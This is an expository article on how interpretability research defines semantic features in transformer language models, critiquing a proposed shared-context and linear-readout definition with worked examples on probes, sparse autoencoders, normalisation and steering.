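# Defining semantic features in transformers by shared contexts and linear readout

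## What a transformer computes and what "feature" has meant

In research on language models, a semantic feature is a property of a text that a model may track internally, such as which country the text is about. These models are transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current chatbots. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal numbers, often report that a model "has a France feature". To make that claim definite, they need a rule for when two texts share the feature and a rule for when the model's numbers carry it. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) proposes that the feature must take the same value in at least two distinct texts, and that a fixed weighted sum of the model's internal numbers must recover that value. The proposal depends on how a transformer passes information between its parts,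 and it is part of an older debate about what "feature" should mean.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at every position. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. It depends on the token at that position and on the earlier text, so the same word has different hidden states in different sentences. A context c is a token sequence and the position under study, and h(c) is the hidden state in that context.

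Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward module, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to a running sum, a vector at each position called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated the stream as a communication channel. The modules read from it and write to it through matrices, but the stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays until another layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

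Some of the steps are linear, meaning that the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs, and doubling an input doubles its output. Multiplying by a matrix is linear. The formulas below mostly follow *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field. Every W in them is a matrix learned in training.

| Step | Formula | Linear? |
| --- | --- | --- |
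| Adding to the residual stream | h + module output | Yes |
| Attention: where to copy from (QK scores) | softmax(query · key / √d_head), with query = W_Q h and key = W_K h | No |
| Attention: what to copy (OV map) | W_O W_V h | Yes |
| Feedforward layer | W_2 σ(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2 | No |
| Normalisation | subtract the mean of h's numbers, divide by their spread | No, because of the division |
| Unembedding | W_U h | Yes |

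An attention module consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query at the position receiving information and a key at each position it could copy from. The match between query and key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights determine where the head copies from, and the OV map determines what it copies by transforming the hidden state at each source position. The head then adds the weighted sum of the transformed states to the receiving position. In "The capital of France is", a head at "is" might put most of its weight on "France", and the OV map would then carry over some part of the hidden state there. With the weights held fixed, this operation is linear in the states it copies, but the weights are not linear in the hidden states because they are computed by multiplying hidden states together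 and applying an exponential.

The feedforward layer gets its non-linearity from σ, a function that acts on each number separately. The classic choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers σ acts on are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions. Normalisation brings each hidden state to a standard size before it enters a module. For any one input, normalisation amounts to a linear map times a single scale factor, so both Elhage and colleagues and Barez and colleagues fold the linear part into the neighbouring matrices and mostly leave the factor out of their formulas. The final matrix, the unembedding, has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. It gives every token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

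### Directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

Suppose d = 2, the hidden state is (2, 1), and a list of weights w is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is the sum of the products of matching entries, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. A fixed weighted sum like this is a linear readout, and w is its readout direction. The hidden state (−2, 4) has the same readout, since 0.6 × (−2) + 0.8 × 4 = 2.0.

The vector w is an arrow of length one, and its multiples form a line through the origin. This line is a subspace, which is the set of all vectors you can get by adding up multiples of some chosen vectors. A plane through the origin in three dimensions is another example. The projection of a state onto the line is the point on the line closest to that state. Both states project to the same point, 2.0 × w = (1.2, 1.6). The remainder is (0.8, −0.6) for the first state and (−3.2, 2.4) for the second. Both remainders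 are at right angles to w, so they don't affect the readout. If the readout measured "about France", the two states would get the same score even though they are quite different.

Every row of the unembedding is a readout of this kind, built into the model. A probe is a readout that a researcher fits from examples. The researcher collects hidden states from many contexts, labels each context (France or not France), trains a small classifier to predict the label from the hidden state, and tests it on contexts held back from training. The probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the label is defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black against white stones reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone"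 reached 99 percent. A high score shows that the property can be decoded from the hidden state, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the property. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, cites earlier experiments in which probes also fit random labels, and others in which a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much the model's own task depended on the property.

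A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network, and it learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, wrote the approximation as

x ≈ b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + …

where x is the internal vector, b is a constant, the d_i are the dictionary's directions and each f_i(x) is the amount of one direction in x. To get f_i(x), the SAE takes a weighted sum of x's numbers, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. Training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction and also the total size of the f_i, and the second penalty pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. A person, or another model, then has to look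 at the texts on which an entry is active and work out what it tracks.

### Rival meanings of "feature"

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of "feature" in *Toy Models of Superposition* and were not confident in any of them. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature. They found this too loose, because "cat" and "car" seem like features whereas "cat plus car" seems like a mixture of two. A narrower definition ties features to concepts that people understand. It fits the field's first examples, such as curve detectors in vision models, but excludes anything a model has learned that people don't yet understand. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold and might well rely on some chemical structure unknown to people.

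Their working definition of a feature was a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, objected that it assumes the world has ready-made properties, each of which would get its own place in the network.

Bricken and colleagues gave another reason for doubt with a small calculation. Suppose a model has one neuron that either fires or does not, and must handle four equally common and mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must spread its prediction evenly over three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the prediction is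 always split between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favors the neuron that mixes A with B. A model with one neuron is far from "sufficiently large", so the calculation does not show what happens in the limit. But the same team also trained networks under constraints so tight that only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still responded to more than one feature.

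Features can also be the variables of the algorithm that a network runs. Smith's example is a loop counter, which a network might well contain even though it would match nothing in the input or output. Someone who looked only at the texts on which the counter was active would have trouble interpreting it. Smith also doubted that every piece of know-how has its own variable. A chess program could move its knights legally by using a collection of small heuristics, without any variable for the rule.

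In much recent work, a feature is a direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, defines features as "directions in activation space corresponding to interpretable concepts", where activation space is the space of all possible values of an internal vector. Directions have an advantage over single coordinates because the residual stream has no preferred axes. As Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the seventeenth number in a hidden state to mean anything. There is some reason to expect it of neurons in the feedforward layer, since σ acts on them one by one. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace a feature and leave it to experiment to determine whether a given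 one is meaningful. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a feature is a unit in an SAE's dictionary.

### Content and vehicle

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) traces the inconsistent use of "feature" to a standard distinction in the philosophy of mind between a representation's content and its vehicle. The content is what the representation is about, such as France. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that carries the content, such as a neuron or a direction. "The France feature" can therefore mean a fact about a text, which one can check without a model, or a direction in a d-dimensional space, which would exist even if nobody had worked out what it tracked.

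Human concepts and arbitrary functions of the input are contents, while subspaces and SAE units are vehicles. The remaining definitions mix the two. "A property that would get its own neuron" is a content identified by the vehicle it would have. "A direction corresponding to an interpretable concept" is a vehicle identified by its content, and this definition excludes directions that nobody can interpret and concepts that a model doesn't store as directions. A variable in the network's algorithm can be either, just as "variable" in programming can mean a value or the slot in memory that holds it. The distinction matters when counting features, because the number of concepts and the number of directions can differ. It also matters when asking whether a feature is linear, because that question only makes sense for vehicles.

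Some recent papers use separate words for the content and its vehicle. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses "feature" for the pattern in the input, "feature vector" for the direction that encodes it and "feature activation" for how strongly the pattern is present. Barez and colleagues call the content a "concept", meaning a reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. They reserve "feature" for a geometric structure that predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. Saurez and colleagues instead use "feature" for the content. Their semantic feature is a function that assigns each context a value, which is as broad as the first definition that Elhage and colleagues rejected. They cover the vehicle in a separate requirement on the hidden state.

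### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of this research connects contents to vehicles through the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions. Elhage and colleagues gave two reasons in 2022 to expect this. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can read a property in a single step if it lies along a direction, but not if it is stored non-linearly. They added that the feature is almost certainly a non-linear function of the input. A model may need many layers to compute that a passage about Marseille concerns France, and the hypothesis covers only the form in which the model represents the result.

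Smith distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, that all or the vast majority are. Smith thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form speculative, and warned against assuming that the cases researchers have found are typical of the rest. Later evidence counts against the strong form. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including days of the week and months of the year, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in circles. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some features well. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

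How much a circular feature counts against the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that a linear feature can have more than one dimension. Capturing the days of the week, for example, takes a plane rather than a single direction, and a plane is a linear subspace.

The weak form, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues observe that a defender can always answer a counterexample by saying that it was not one of the "some" features. They counted 612 papers that used the hypothesis by name up to December 2025, including 447 from that year, and many of these assume it to justify a linear method. They propose tying each claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of texts. The feature is then linearly represented if some matrix W and offset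 b make W h + b predict its value with an average error no greater than a tolerance ε. By this definition, "the model has a linear France feature" is not yet a hypothesis, because it doesn't specify the layer, texts or tolerance. The claim that the model uses what the readout finds is separate, and testing it requires intervening on the hidden state.

Yao and colleagues find a further ambiguity, between the direction that reads a feature out of a hidden state and the direction one would add to write it in. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a change of units doubles the first coordinate of every state, so that (2, 1) becomes (4, 1). For the readout to still give 2.0, its first weight must be halved, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 0.8). But a displacement from one state to another, such as (1, 0), becomes (2, 0). Because readouts and displacements respond in opposite ways to the same change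 of units, a good readout direction for France need not be a direction that pushes the model towards France. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make a related distinction between features that a model embeds linearly and features that one can decode linearly.

Saurez and colleagues base their definition on decoding. Their example is a pair of phrases, "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower". A reader immediately sees that both refer to the same country, but the phrases share no words and differ in length, and a transformer computes a different hidden state, a list of d numbers, for each. Anyone who claims that the model has a France feature needs to explain what those two hidden states have in common.

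## The definition: a shared value and a linear readout

Saurez and colleagues write a context as c = (x_1, …, x_n; i), where the x's are the tokens and i is the position, and a semantic feature as a function f with a value f(c) for each context. For a classification task there are finitely many values, say K of them, such as the names of countries. A feature is *communicable* if it meets two conditions:

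1. There are distinct contexts c_1 and c_2 with f(c_1) = f(c_2).
2. There is a list of weights φ, one for each token in the vocabulary, such that φ · W_U h(c) = g(f(c)) for all contexts c, where g is some function that turns feature values into numbers.

The definition combines a shared-context condition with linear decodability. The weights φ combine the token scores W_U h(c) into one number. If φ is 1 for "Paris", −1 for "Seoul" and 0 for every other token, the number is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Seoul". Because both steps are linear, the same number can be read directly from the hidden state as w · h(c), with w = φ · W_U. The equation requires every context about France to give the same number, whatever else the context contains. The definition also allows an attention head's OV map in place of W_U.

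The table gives a worked example of the feature "which country is this about". The hidden states are invented and have only two numbers each, and the readout direction is again w = (0.6, 0.8).

| Token sequence | Position | f(c) | h(c) | w · h(c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | France | France | (2, 1) | 2 |
| the country of the Eiffel Tower | Tower | France | (−2, 4) | 2 |
| I flew from Marseille to Seoul | Marseille | France | (0, 2.5) | 2 |
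| I flew from Marseille to Seoul | Seoul | South Korea | (5, −5) | −1 |
| the country of the Han River | River | South Korea | (−3, 1) | −1 |
| Bananas are yellow | yellow | none | (4, −3) | 0 |

Both conditions hold for these six contexts, with g(France) = 2, g(South Korea) = −1 and g(none) = 0. The sentence about the flight appears twice because the same tokens make a different context at each position. The value "none" is there because f must assign a value to every context, including those about bananas.

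Someone also has to decide the value of f at the word "to" in the flight sentence, or at "Paris" in "Paris, Texas". The feature's name doesn't determine these values. Lee and colleagues compare two studies that use the name "gender" for different functions. One tested whether "king" could be turned into "queen", and the other looked for gender bias in sentences about a nurse.

### Sharing a value

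The shared-context condition depends only on f, not on the model. It requires just one pair of contexts with the same value, so a feature with K values meets it once there are K + 1 contexts, because two of them must share a value. It excludes only features that give every context a different value, such as "the exact text and position". A function that labels the first two rows of the table "France" and assigns all other values by coin toss would pass. The two contexts could also be nearly identical, such as the same sentence with and without a comma.

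Saurez and colleagues clearly intend something stronger, since they explain the condition by saying that meaningful features appear in different surface forms. Barez and colleagues add, in their account of concepts, that the meaning has to stay the same across contexts. For example, the word "bank" expresses one concept in a text about money and another in a text about a river.

A better condition would therefore require two kinds of context. Each value should occur in several contexts that express it in different words, as "Marseille" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" do for France. Other contexts should share a word but differ in value, such as "Paris" in France and "Paris" in Texas. Without the second kind, a readout that only detects the word "Paris" could be mistaken for one that tracks the country.

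### Readouts that keep the values apart

If every weight in φ is zero and g is 0 for every value, both sides of the equation are 0 in every context, so it holds. Under this reading, any feature that meets the first condition is communicable in any transformer, even an untrained one, and the invariant-subspace theorem that Saurez and colleagues derive from the definition places no constraint on the hidden states. Their wording avoids the problem by requiring that the feature's value be recoverable, but the formula omits this requirement. To include it, g must assign different numbers to different values. A non-constant g isn't enough. If g gave 1 to both France and South Korea and 0 to "none", we could only tell from the readout whether a text was about a country.

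With g repaired in this way, a single readout has to place all K values on one line. If the equation holds exactly, this adds no restriction. Suppose there are K readouts, one per country, and each gives 1 for its own country and 0 for the others. Multiplying the first readout by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on, then adding the results, produces a single readout that gives each country its number in the list.

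However, errors also add up. If each of the K readouts can be off by e, the total can be off by (1 + 2 + … + K)e = K(K + 1)e/2, while neighbouring countries are only 1 apart. With five countries, the total is sure to identify the right one only if e is below 1/30, whereas the separate readouts work for any e below 1/2. With 200 countries, e must be below 1/40,200. Other weightings allow somewhat larger errors, but the permitted error still shrinks roughly as 1/K².

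The same thing happens when the days of the week are seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius one. Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart in the plane, but when all seven are projected onto any line, the closest two are at most 0.19 apart. A single readout can in principle distinguish the days, but two readouts leave far more room for error.

The remedy is to allow several readouts at once. Lee and colleagues do this by replacing the list of weights with a matrix W that has one row per readout, and adding an offset b. K − 1 readouts of the 0-or-1 kind are enough for K values, since the Kth is 1 minus the sum of the others. The offset would make no difference in the original formula, where g can absorb any constant, but it matters when the target numbers are fixed in advance. Yao and colleagues point out that if a constant vector is added to every hidden state, a readout with an adjustable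 offset can still give the same results, but one without an offset generally can't.

### Reading through the unembedding or an attention head

In the smallest GPT-2 model, W_U turns 768 numbers into 50,257 token scores. If W_U has rank d, meaning that every change to the hidden state changes some score, then for any readout direction w there is a φ with φ · W_U = w, although the weights in φ may not make sense as a selection of tokens. Decodability through the unembedding is then the same as decodability by any linear probe on the state that enters the unembedding.

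In GPT-2, the unembedding barely has rank d. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examines the singular values of W_U, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks a set of d perpendicular directions. These values drop sharply to nearly zero at about the 755th of the 768. Some neurons write almost exclusively to these last directions, so they can make the hidden state larger without directly changing the token scores. One can still read a property stored there, but if W_U shrinks a direction by a factor of 1,000, the weights in φ must be correspondingly large.

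*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) uses a wider "dark space", a notion from Cancedda (2024), made up of the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values. The initial token of a text lies almost entirely in this space, so attention heads can put their weight on that token without distorting the scores. A feature stored in the dark space would count as communicable under the formula despite having almost no direct effect on the next token. A limit on the size of φ would exclude it.

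A single attention head is a much tighter constraint. Its OV map is the product of W_V, which maps d dimensions to d_head, and W_O, which maps them back to d. In the smallest GPT-2, d is 768 and d_head is 64, so for any φ the readout direction φ · W_O W_V lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. If a France direction is orthogonal to that subspace, the head can't copy information along that direction. But each layer has 12 heads, and 12 × 64 = 768, so together they may cover every direction. Claiming that some head in the layer could read a direction can therefore be as uninformative as the claim about the unembedding, unless we specify which head.

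It also has to specify the layer. W_U acts on the last layer's output, so a property that can be decoded there may not be decodable in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues note that the theoretical arguments they review for linear representation apply only to the final layer, whereas in experiments linear structure tends to be clearest in the middle of the network. They list the reason for this as an open problem.

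### Tolerances and sets of contexts

Normalisation alone prevents real hidden states from satisfying the equation exactly. Llama models, for example, divide a hidden state by the root mean square of its numbers before each module. The root mean square is about 1.58 for (2, 1) and 3.16 for (−2, 4), so two readouts that were both 2 before the division become 1.26 and 0.63 after it. Saurez and colleagues prove that normalisation maps a feature's direction to another fixed direction, but the strength of the signal changes by a factor that depends on the context, and their equation concerns the strength. It is also impossible to check the equation in "all contexts", which include gibberish and languages that the model has never seen.

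Garg and colleagues specify a tolerance ε and a set of texts S, and require the readout to be within ε of the feature's value for every text in S. Just one text with a larger error makes the claim false. Lee and colleagues instead apply the tolerance to the average error. If each wrong label counts as an error of 1 and ε is 0.05, their definition allows five wrong labels in a hundred.

A constant readout, which ignores the hidden state, can pass a test based on average error. If 3 percent of texts are about France, always answering "not France" gives an average error of only 0.03. The tolerance therefore has to be well below the error of the best constant guess.

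A small S can also let a readout fit arbitrary labels. Each context in S gives one equation for the d weights in w. If there are at most d contexts, and no hidden state among them is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution for any labels. The country task of Saurez and colleagues has 5 classes with 39 phrases each, and a hidden state in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers. A readout from the full hidden state could probably match random labels on all 195 phrases. Saurez and colleagues measured individual attention heads, and they excluded supervised probes from their comparison because these tended to overfit. A fair test needs contexts that weren't used to choose the weights.

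Success on one set may also not carry over to another. Lee and colleagues cite GloVe, a 2014 method that gives each word a fixed vector. By adding and subtracting these vectors, researchers correctly solved 75 percent of analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what" on one test, but less than 30 percent on a larger test.

### "France or bananas"

Suppose one readout gives 1 for contexts about France and 0 for all others, and another does the same for bananas. Adding their weights produces a readout that gives 1 for contexts about exactly one of the topics and 0 for contexts about neither, so "about France or bananas" is linearly decodable. A text about both, such as one about a shipment of bananas to Marseille, would get a 2, but we can treat that as a third value, "both", or leave such texts out of S. "About France or bananas" also meets the shared-context condition more easily than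 "about France" does, since more contexts have the value.

The recipe works for any pair of features with readouts like these, so 300 such features would give 44,850 pairs. Requiring linear decodability therefore does not rule out mixtures like the "cat plus car" of Elhage and colleagues, and neither condition picks out natural concepts.

A possible criterion is economy. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model's internal vector for any one text is a sum of at most k active feature directions. They compare dictionaries of directions by their total size and by how many entries they need per text. In their example, someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until the person wants to describe a tree on its own, which takes both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

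"France or bananas" is wasteful for a similar reason. An entry that was equally active for both topics would add the same vector to both kinds of text, so a second entry would be needed to distinguish them. If each topic has its own entry, no second entry is needed. Peng and colleagues prove that if the features are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that describes every text exactly must use at least twice as many entries for some texts.

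The proof requires every combination of k features to occur in some text. If each context has only one country, as in the table, "France" and "South Korea" never occur together, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. Peng and colleagues also stress that the theorem doesn't prove that atomic features exist. Their evidence for atomic features is indirect. They trained sparse autoencoders on five collections of text, and any two autoencoders shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was mostly zero and never more than 15 percent.

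Economy is also a property of a whole dictionary, so one cannot check it for a single feature. Training may also favour a mixture. In the calculation by Bricken and colleagues, it favoured a neuron that responded to two unrelated features over a neuron that responded to only one. A definition that excluded all mixtures would have no term for what that neuron responds to.

### A working definition

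After these repairs, a claim about decodability has to begin by naming a model, a layer, whether the hidden state is taken before or after normalisation, and a set S of labelled contexts. It also needs an error tolerance ε below 1/2 and an acceptable failure rate δ. A feature f is then linearly decodable over S if:

1. each value of f occurs in several contexts in S that express it in different words, and S also includes contexts that share some of those words but have a different value;
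2. a matrix W and an offset b, chosen without using S, place W h(c) + b within ε of the point g(f(c)) for all but a fraction δ of the contexts in S;
3. g gives each value its own point, and any two points are at least 1 apart;
4. δ is well below the failure rate of the best constant guess.

Since the points are at least 1 apart and ε is below 1/2, the point nearest to the readout gives the right value in every context that isn't a failure. If the claim is about what one attention head can copy, W must also have the form Φ W_O W_V for that head, where each row of Φ is a φ. The readout in the table has no error and its three target numbers are at least 1 apart, though six contexts would be far too few for a real test. "France or bananas" still meets the definition, so calling f a concept requires a separate argument.

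Some other definitions also require causal relevance. Lee and colleagues divide theirs into "representation formation", which is close to clause 2, and "representation use", which requires that a specified change to the hidden state produce the corresponding change in the output. Barez and colleagues include both in their definition of "feature", and expect strengthening or suppressing a feature to influence the behaviour associated with its concept.

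Lee and colleagues also discuss a 2024 definition by Park and colleagues, which starts from pairs that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen". The pairs must belong to a shared subspace, a linear probe must be able to measure the concept, and adding a vector must be able to change it. This definition suits gender well but is harder to apply to something like the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no natural counterpart.

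The main argument for a causal requirement is that decodable information may have no effect on what the model does. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model that refuses some requests. A probe may predict refusals from one layer only because something earlier in the network affects both that layer and the refusal.

If causal relevance is part of the definition, whether a feature exists depends on which intervention a researcher tries. When an intervention fails, the model may not use the France information, or the researcher may have pushed along the wrong direction, since a direction that works well for readout may not work well when added. It is therefore clearer to show first that a feature can be decoded and treat the model's use of it as a further claim.

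Requiring causal relevance would not exclude "France or bananas" either. If adding one direction makes a model more likely to write about France and adding another does the same for bananas, adding both could well promote both topics. Barez and colleagues define a polysemantic neuron similarly, as one that activates strongly for two distinct concepts and, when manipulated, affects the behaviour associated with each.

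## What a linear readout forces on hidden states

If a fixed weighted sum of a hidden state's coordinates gives 2 for every text about France, the hidden states of those texts must have something in common. Saurez and colleagues argue that these states share a subspace, and that this is why simple tools like linear probes work on deep, non-linear networks. Attention heads and the unembedding apply linear maps to the residual stream, so in their view any feature that passes through one of these maps must be linearly readable. Their Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem states that a communicable feature f has a subspace S_f, the same for all contexts, that contains the "f-relevant component" of every hidden state, but their proof establishes much less.

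### The theorem and its proof

The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose w · h(c_1) = w · h(c_2). Then w · (h(c_1) − h(c_2)) = 0, so the two states differ only at right angles to w.
2. Split each state into h(c) = h_f(c) + η(c). The relevant part h_f(c) has the same readout as h(c), and the irrelevant part η(c) is at right angles to w.
3. Let S_f be the span of all the relevant parts, which is the smallest subspace that contains them.

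With w = (1, 0), the states (1, 5) and (1, −3) both have a readout of 1. Their difference, (0, 8), is at right angles to w, so step 1 holds. The error is in step 2, where Saurez and colleagues state that the split is unique. The relevant part only needs a readout of 1, so it can be (1, t) for any number t, and t can differ between the two states.

| Relevant part of (1, 5) | Relevant part of (1, −3) | Their span |
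| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | the line along w |
| (1, 5) | (1, 5) | the line along (1, 5) |
| (1, 5) | (1, −3) | the whole plane |

All three rows meet the conditions of the proof. In the last row, nothing counts as irrelevant and S_f is the entire space, so the theorem holds trivially, since every hidden state lies in the space of all hidden states.

We can make the split unique by requiring the relevant part to be a multiple of w. The relevant part is then the projection of the state onto w, and S_f is the line along w. This split doesn't constrain the hidden states, because we can project any state onto any line, even one chosen at random in an untrained model. The constraint comes from assuming that the readout gives the same number in every context about France, and it is a loose one. In Llama 3 8B, this single equation leaves the states for France free to differ in 4,095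 of 4,096 dimensions. With five countries and four readouts, 4,092 dimensions remain free.

A linear readout of f can exist even when S_f doesn't contain all the information about f, contrary to another claim by Saurez and colleagues. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 1) for texts about France and (0, 0) for all others. The direction w = (1, 0) separates the two groups perfectly. If we remove the part of each state along w, we are left with (0, 1) and (0, 0), from which we can still determine whether the text is about France. A model can store the same fact in several places, so one readout doesn't rule out others.

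### The bound of K − 1 dimensions

Saurez and colleagues add that a feature with K linearly separable values needs a subspace of at most K − 1 dimensions. Their proof represents each value by a single point, such as the average hidden state of its contexts. They argue that separable points must be affinely independent, meaning that no point lies in the smallest flat space (such as a line or plane) that contains the others.

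The seven days of the week, arranged on a circle, are a counterexample. A straight line can separate any one day from the other six, just as one can cut a corner off a heptagon. Yet all seven points lie in one plane, so they span only two dimensions and are not affinely independent. If the argument were right, seven separable values would always span six dimensions.

The bound itself is correct for a simpler reason, which is that any K points fit into K − 1 dimensions, whether or not they are separable. For example, two points lie on a line and three lie in a plane. K − 1 readouts are also enough when the highest of K scores decides the value, since it depends only on the differences between one score and each of the others.

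This limits how many dimensions are needed to read a feature, but a model may use more. For a yes-or-no feature, one readout is enough, and Saurez and colleagues conclude that the subspace has exactly one dimension. But in the example with (1, 1) and (0, 0), the feature can also be read along a second, perpendicular direction.

### Normalisation

Before a module reads the residual stream, normalisation changes both the length and the direction of what it reads. Saurez and colleagues write a state as h(c) = α(c) d + η(c), where d is the feature's fixed direction, α(c) is its strength in context c and η(c) is everything else, at right angles to d. LayerNorm, one version of normalisation, subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation σ(c), multiplies each number by its own learned factor and adds a learned constant. Every step except the division is the same for all contexts, so the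 feature's direction becomes another fixed direction, unless all the numbers in d are equal, in which case subtracting the mean removes it.

After this transformation, a readout along the feature's new direction can also pick up other parts of the state. Let d = (1, −1, 0), let the rest of the state be η = (1, 1, −2), and let the learned factors be 2, 1 and 1. Both vectors already average zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing. Leaving out the division, d becomes (2, −1, 0) and η becomes (2, 1, −2). Their dot product was 0 but is now 3, so a readout along the new d would include part of η. The correct weights are (0.5, −1, 0), which give 2α for the feature αd and 0 for η. Saurez and colleagues conclude that a probe along the transformed direction recovers the feature's strength up to scale, but this is true only if the rest of the state remains at right angles to that direction.

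Dividing by σ(c) rules out an exact match with the equation in the definition, but a claim about which readout is highest can still hold after normalisation, because the division doesn't change their order. For example, if one readout gives 6 for France and another gives 2 for South Korea, dividing both by 4 leaves 1.5 and 0.5, so the readout for France is still higher.

### Reading a feature and writing it

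For a feature with two values, the proof of the dimension bound uses the line through the two class averages, which differs from the line along w. In the worked example with w = (0.6, 0.8), the three states for France average (0, 2.5) and the two for South Korea average (1, −2). The difference between these averages is (−1, 4.5), which is at an angle of about 49 degrees to w. It equals 3w plus (−2.8, 2.1), and the second part lies along the direction in which texts about the same country differ from one another. A good readout is unaffected by that variation, but turning a typical South Korea state into a typical France state requires adding the second part as well as 3w.

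The definition that starts from pairs such as "king" and "queen" separates the two roles more formally. It comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Let u_y be the row of the unembedding for token y. Because softmax turns differences between scores into ratios of probabilities,

ln( P(queen) / P(king) ) = h · (u_queen − u_king).

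If the differences u_queen − u_king, u_woman − u_man and so on all point in one direction, that direction measures gender. When the next word is one of such a pair, the log-odds between the two words are a linear readout of the hidden state. Intervening on gender requires a different vector, the difference between the hidden states of two texts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Park and colleagues prove that this vector has a positive readout for gender and a readout of zero for every concept that can vary independently of gender. Adding it to a hidden state therefore changes the odds of "queen" over "king" but not, for example, the odds of "King" over "king".

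Suppose the readout direction for "about France, not South Korea" is (1, 0), and the one for "written in French" is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to a state raises both readouts by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the country readout by 1 and doesn't change the language readout. The best vector to add for one feature therefore depends on the readout directions of the other features.

Park and colleagues also show that training doesn't determine the angles between these vectors. If we multiply every u_y by an invertible matrix and every hidden state by the transpose of its inverse, the token probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the dot products. But the line along w, the only part of the theorem's conclusion that remained, can change. The earlier change of units turned the readout direction (0.6, 0.8) into (0.3, 0.8) and moved the states on the old line to the line along (1.2, 0.8). The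 readout gives the same values as before, but the line along the new readout direction contains different states. Yao and colleagues describe the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If models with identical outputs count as the same, the France readout is a fact about the model, but the line depends on a choice of coordinates.

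Park and colleagues choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. They estimate a suitable geometry from how the rows of the unembedding vary across the vocabulary, which gives a formula for turning a measuring direction into an intervening one. More than one geometry meets the requirement, and they have no principle for choosing among them. In LLaMA-2 7B, they found a common measuring direction for 26 of 27 concepts, all except the relation between a thing and its part. When they added the intervening vector for gender to the hidden state for "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and at higher strengths "king" dropped out of the top five.

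Many steering methods nevertheless add the probe's own weights to the hidden state. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call this a "type mismatch", because a probe maps states to numbers and is not a displacement of a state. Their alternative, dual steering, adds the probe to the probability-weighted average of the u_y, then finds the hidden state that would produce the new average. Among all states with a given probe score, this picks the one whose output probabilities differ least from the original, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They tried both methods on Gemma 3 4B with a sentence ending "to build and", to change the next verb to the third person. Ordinary steering moved much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it directly from words like "maintain" to "maintains".

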